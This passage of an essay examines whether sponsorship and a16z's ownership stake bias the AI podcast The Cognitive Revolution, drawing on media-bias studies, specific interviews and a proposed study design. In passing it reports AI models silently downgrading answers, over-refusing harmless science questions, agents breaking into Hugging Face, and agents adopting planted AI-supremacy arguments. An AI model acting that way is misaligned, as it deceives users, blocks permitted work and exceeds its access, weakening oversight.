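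| Publication | Share of its advertising revenue from mutual funds | Typical chance of a positive mention | Increase for each $1 million of advertising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kiplinger's | 28% | 0.08% | 0.1 percentage points |
| SmartMoney | 16% | 0.2% | 0.2 percentage points |
| Money | 15% | 0.5% | 0.2 percentage points |
| Wall Street Journal | 3.8% | | No clear effect |
| New York Times | 1.1% | | No clear effect |

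At Kiplinger's, an extra $1 million in advertising more than doubled a fund's chance of praise. By the same estimates, eight or nine of the 100 funds on Money's list would have been different without the influence of advertising, as would more than a fifth of the funds the other two magazines recommended.

Reuter and Zitzewitz tested other explanations for the result. They controlled for the funds' later performance, in case advertisers' funds were better in unmeasured ways. They also used a company's advertising in two of the magazines to predict its advertising in the third, in case the company had a special appeal to the third magazine's readers. The result held in both tests. Companies that began advertising in Money in the six months before the list came out were also more likely to appear on it. These findings are weaker evidence than randomly assigning advertisements would give, but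 together they make influence the most likely explanation.

The magazines favoured advertisers' funds in their praise but did not clearly criticise them any less. This bias seems to have cost readers little, because the favoured funds performed about as well as the ones they displaced. Advertisers benefited more, since one positive mention was associated with new investment worth 7 to 15% of a fund's assets over the following year. Refusing advertisements did not guarantee good advice either. Consumer Reports takes none, and the American share funds it recommended returned 0.13 percentage points a month less than similar funds, although the gap was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for risk.

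Car recalls are closer to the kind of news that could embarrass an AI company. In *Advertising Spending and Media Bias* (2021), Beattie, Durante and colleagues compared car makers' advertising in US newspapers with the papers' coverage of safety recalls from 2000 to 2014. Newspapers gave less coverage to recalls by manufacturers that had advertised in them more regularly over the previous two years. The effect was stronger for severe recalls and where online platforms competed with newspapers for advertising, and weaker where newspapers competed for readers. Beattie and colleagues also found suggestive evidence that less coverage of recalls was associated with more fatal accidents.

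A regular sponsor such as Anthropic could provide about a quarter of Labenz's advertising income. Kiplinger's, the magazine where advertising made the largest proportional difference, got about that share from the whole mutual fund industry. Labenz also reads the advertisements himself, so he knows who his sponsors are.

Other differences also weaken the comparison. A magazine can swap one fund for a nearly identical one without readers noticing, but listeners who know the subject can notice when an interviewer skips an obvious question. The damage to reputation would also fall on Labenz personally. Competition for readers reduced bias in newspapers, and listeners have many other AI podcasts to choose from, but this helps less if those shows have the same sponsors. The recall study suggests looking for missing stories as well as soft questions.

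### Two guests after the sale

On 9 June 2025, Labenz released an hour-long interview with Matt Perault, head of AI policy at Andreessen Horowitz. The firm had announced about seven weeks earlier that it was buying Turpentine. Perault wants governments to punish harmful uses of AI and leave its development alone, mainly so that start-ups can compete with the largest companies.

Labenz clearly disclosed the purchase to listeners in the introduction to The Cognitive Revolution's *a16z on Protecting Little Tech*. He said that he alone was responsible for choosing guests and questions, that nobody had pressured him or given him anything to have Perault on, and that no topic was off limits.

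Labenz then challenged the firm's main principle. He compared the most advanced AI research to experiments that make viruses more dangerous, where an accident could do great harm. Perault replied that society gives researchers freedom because their work may be valuable, and punishes misuse. Labenz objected that punishment can come too late. If Covid came from a laboratory, which he took no position on, fining the laboratory after more than ten million deaths would achieve little. Perault pointed out that the pandemic had not led governments to stop such research. Labenz said he would support a rule against creating especially contagious or deadly viruses.

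They also disagreed about competition. Bills like New York's RAISE Act would apply only to perhaps five to 15 developers. Labenz considered that scope modest, but for Perault it was the whole problem, because he feared such rules would make it normal for only a few companies to build the most advanced models. Labenz answered that the cost of training was already limiting the field to a few companies. He regularly asks people which companies belong in the top tier, and nobody has ever named more than ten.

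Labenz was less persistent about secrecy. He asked whether Perault would support a rule making OpenAI, Anthropic and Google report what the AI systems in their laboratories can do. Perault said many transparency rules probably violate the First Amendment, and proposed a fact sheet for consumers with details such as the date when a model's training data ends. That fact sheet would not cover the systems in the laboratories, which Labenz had asked about, but he moved on to the size thresholds in the bills. Perault also mentioned a proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws. Labenz did not follow up, although it would have been natural to ask whether the firm supported it.

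Labenz may have been going easy on his new part-owner, or he may have been short of time. He lets other guests' answers go unchallenged too. He was more combative than Torenberg appears to have been when interviewing Perault and a colleague on the firm's own podcast. The chapter titles of a16z's *The Little Tech Agenda for AI* include "fear narratives" and one about how people misinterpret the firm's position.

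The other guest was Alex Bores, the New York State Assembly member who sponsored the RAISE Act. He said the bill would require the largest developers to publish and follow safety plans, disclose critical safety incidents, and withhold any model that failed their own tests. It concerns disasters that kill at least 100 people or do at least $1 billion of damage. a16z objected to the bill. The firm's *The Precautionary Empire* includes it among "burdensome regulations" that could hold back AI developers.

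Bores was running for Congress when he appeared on Labenz's live show in December 2025, and Leading the Future, a super PAC partly funded by Andreessen Horowitz, was campaigning against him. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited sums on American elections if they stay independent of the candidates. Bores said the group had $100 million from Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman and others, and had increased its planned spending against him from $2 million to at least $10 million. Odd Lots' *Meet the Politician the AI Industry Is Trying to Stop* (2025), an interview from the same week, also presents the RAISE Act as the main reason for the campaign against him.

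Labenz brought up the campaign himself. According to The Cognitive Revolution's transcript, he named the firm as a backer and said he didn't understand why it objected to a computer scientist who had worked at the software company Palantir. He wondered whether the advertisements might do the AI industry more harm than good. Bores thought they were helping him, because voters learned from them that he would regulate AI, which most voters like. He suspected they were meant as a warning to other candidates and to New York's governor, who was about to decide whether to sign the bill.

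Labenz raised the matter again with his next guest, former White House AI adviser Dean Ball. He called Bores's approach "relatively light touch", though he found it fairly honourable that the group was campaigning on the issue it cared about. In The Cognitive Revolution's feed, the episode was billed as explaining "why a16z-backed ads are targeting him". This coverage suggests that Labenz was not trying to protect the firm.

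But neither the conversation with Bores nor the show notes mentioned the firm's connection to the podcast. Labenz said the following month that he and the firm jointly owned the show, so listeners should have heard about it. The omission is odd because disclosing the connection would have made Labenz look more independent. He had disclosed it in a prepared introduction to the Perault interview, and it is probably easier to forget during a live conversation.

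Labenz was gentler with Bores than with Perault. He mostly asked how the bill and the election were going. His hardest question was whether Bores trusted his former employer, Palantir, at a time when the government might use its technology for surveillance. Bores replied that he had left in 2019 because the company renewed a contract with the immigration authorities. Labenz's co-host pressed harder on the bill, asking what it counted as an extreme risk and whether it ignored crimes already common in cryptocurrency trading.

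The difference is partly due to Labenz having already examined the bill that spring, in an interview of an hour and 44 minutes on The Cognitive Revolution. He described himself there as a sort of red teamer for the bill, and the chapter list includes open-source models, companies "Grading Their Own Homework" and the risks of models that companies use only internally. But he also called the bill about the least burdensome regulation anyone could realistically expect to pass, and the episode notes linked to a page for people who wanted to support it. If he favoured either guest, it was the one the podcast's part-owner was trying to defeat.

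His concern about AI safety is the simplest explanation for that. The two interviews are good evidence that the firm didn't keep him from criticising it on an important subject, but they don't show how he would have treated Perault if the firm had never bought the network.

### When the sponsor is the news

Anthropic is the show's most regular sponsor, so the show's coverage of Anthropic's troubles is a useful test of whether sponsorship affects it. In June 2026 the company released Fable 5, its most capable public model at the time, and had to apologise within days. According to complaints summarised by Morning Digest (2026), Fable had been silently redirecting or downgrading some answers, including answers to questions suspected of being about AI development. Anthropic admitted making the wrong trade-off and added on-screen alerts. Scientists also complained that the model's safety filters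 flagged harmless questions about biology and chemistry.

Builders needed to know this, since they can't properly judge a model that gives them worse answers without notice. The hosts of AI in the AM did cover the refusals. The highlights they released on 13 June follow the launch "in real workflows, from safety gates and API refusals to autonomous coding", according to The Cognitive Revolution's description. These refusals directly affected builders because other companies' software uses a model through its API. In the same edition, Geoffrey Irving and Daniel Murfet argue that researchers should be able to offer guarantees about alignment before AI systems begin improving themselves.

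AI in 15, a short daily news podcast, released an episode the same day. Its hosts said they had spent all week on the silent guardrails and the apology, then turned to a bigger story. According to AI in 15's *June 13, 2026* (2026), the US government had ordered Anthropic on Friday evening to withdraw Fable 5 and a related model, and the company had switched both off for every customer. Labenz and Narayanan had already finished that week's live mornings, so it would be unfair to blame them for treating the launch as if Fable 5 would remain available.

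AI in 15 seems to have concentrated on what Anthropic had hidden and its apology, while the highlights covered refusals among many other experiences with the model, including 3D design and legal reasoning. A sponsor would presumably prefer the second approach, but a programme whose guests build things would probably take it anyway, and Labenz treats non-sponsors' products in much the same way. AI in 15, as a 15-minute news programme, also has less room for demonstrations.

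The notes for the August highlights are unusually detailed, which allows a closer look. The highlights begin with who checks the leading AI companies. Most of the criticism is of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, whose agents had broken into Hugging Face. Alex Turner, who had resigned from Google DeepMind, called OpenAI "negligent. Very negligent" for failing to monitor its agents' reasoning after publishing so much research on how to do it. His account is fairly favorable to Anthropic. Turner had spent two months trying to get Google to adopt limits on military use, after the US government put pressure on Anthropic over the same issue.

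Anthropic did get some scrutiny the next morning, when Narayanan went through the company's redacted August risk report, which covered a model available only inside Anthropic. In response, Labenz proposed limiting how much more computing power a company could use to train its next internal model than it had used for its best released model. He also suggested speed limits for AI agents, such as a maximum number of actions a minute, so that monitoring could keep up. Both rules would restrict Anthropic, which buys advertising slots from him.

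A smaller mistake in the same episode happened to favour Anthropic. In one study, researchers planted ideas in a team of six AI coding agents to see whether the ideas would spread. An argument for AI supremacy took hold in some models but not in the two Claude models or OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Labenz's synthetic voice introduced the study as new Anthropic research. The Cognitive Revolution corrects the error in its notes, explaining that Anthropic hadn't published the paper and that only one of its authors worked there. People who only listened would have missed the correction. The mistake was probably careless, but small mistakes that favour Anthropic would be worth counting over many episodes.

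OpenAI had the summer's biggest incident, which could explain why it got the harshest treatment in August. Google had advertised on the show the year before, and Turner still criticized it. On the other hand, when Kurenkov and Harris discussed the Hugging Face attack that August on Last Week in AI, they included Anthropic among the companies with similar incidents. A fair comparison would measure how much time each podcast gave to Anthropic's incidents relative to OpenAI's, after allowing for how serious they were.

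### Friendly interviews

Labenz is also friendly to guests whose companies don't pay him, and some of his methods would make a newspaper reporter uncomfortable. In his introduction to the Perault interview, he said he usually shares his questions in advance and lets guests review the edited recording and ask for further cuts. He said nothing meaningful was cut from that conversation.

A researcher who sees the questions in advance can check a figure or find a better example, and may speak more freely knowing that a slip about confidential work can be cut before release. But an executive can also rehearse a way around a difficult question, then ask Labenz to remove an awkward answer. Listeners have to rely on him to tell them whether that happened. The morning programme's live interviews reduce the problem because nobody can take back an answer viewers have already heard, although the hosts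 still choose which parts go into the highlights.

Shapira's complaint that Labenz sounds less worried than he really is also applies to how Labenz treats guests. Labenz saved some of his strongest disagreements with Perault for the introduction, when Perault wasn't there to answer. He warned there about huge training runs without careful testing, and about companies using models internally under looser safety standards than they apply to public ones. Listeners got a clear account of Labenz's opinion, but they would have learned more if he had put both points to Perault.

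Labenz says in his defence that he wants people with very different views to consider the latest evidence together in good faith. In the same introduction, he said he was struck by how much the firm had in common with people who worry about safety, and he expected evidence to settle many of their remaining disagreements. A hostile interview would make this harder. Perault might not come back, and other people from the firm might not come at all. The approach works best with guests who are willing to change their minds, and less well with someone whose job is to defend a company's position.

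A second host can provide some of the missing pushback. When Turner criticised OpenAI's security in August, Narayanan argued that every start-up is held together with duct tape and that large companies live with known security holes for months. Turner replied that OpenAI was ten years old and among the most valuable companies in America, so it could hardly be excused as a young company. The hosts continued the argument between themselves afterwards. Labenz accepted part of Narayanan's point but insisted that AI companies need higher standards. The disagreement helped listeners see which parts of Turner's case held up against objections.

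### How to test for bias

A few episodes can't show whether money affects any of this. Suppose an unbiased host lets an important answer go unchallenged in 40% of interviews. If he interviews a sponsor twice, he would do this both times 16% of the time by chance. A biased host who does it in half of his interviews with sponsors would still challenge the important answers in both interviews a quarter of the time.

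A fair test would compare transcripts from before and after a sale or the start of a sponsorship. Researchers would remove the advertisements, the dates and the names of hosts, guests and companies. Two people who didn't know which shows had which sponsors could then label every question by whether it challenged the guest, whether the guest answered it, and whether the host followed up on an evasive answer. If the two often disagreed, researchers would need to revise the labeling instructions before using the results.

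The researchers would do the same for similar podcasts that had no such change, because hosts might become tougher or softer for other reasons, such as a run of alarming incidents. With invented figures, the share of questions that challenge the guest might look like this:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Podcast with a new sponsor | 30% | 22% | −8 points |
| Comparison podcasts | 28% | 25% | −3 points |

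The comparison would put the effect of the sponsorship at five points.

Detecting such a small effect would take many interviews. If the share typically varies by about 15 points between interviews, 20 interviews in each of the four groups would leave a margin of error of about 13 points. Reducing the margin to five points would take around 140 interviews per group. The Cognitive Revolution has published just over 400 episodes, so a study of the Turpentine sale might be possible, but Labenz has interviewed far too few people from any one sponsor to study each sponsor separately.

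Studying the hosts' questions would miss critics who were never invited, so the researchers should also compare guest lists before and after the change. They should also take a list of AI incidents from an independent source, score each for seriousness, and count how many minutes each podcast spent on it. This would resemble the study of car recalls, with AI companies in place of car makers. If a podcast spent less time on a company's serious incidents after the company became a sponsor, and similar shows didn't, that would be much better evidence than one soft interview.

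Researchers also need to account for the timing of advertisements, because companies advertise most when they launch products, which is also when hosts have the best reason to discuss them. Reuter and Zitzewitz dealt with a similar problem by looking at advertising in other magazines, and researchers could likewise look at a company's spending on other podcasts. A simpler check would be to compare how a show covered a company's launches when the company was a sponsor and when it wasn't.

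Hosts could make the work easier by giving researchers the start and end dates of their sponsorships, the questions they sent guests, and the recordings from before guests asked for cuts. The recordings would be especially useful because researchers can't tell from a published episode what a guest had removed.
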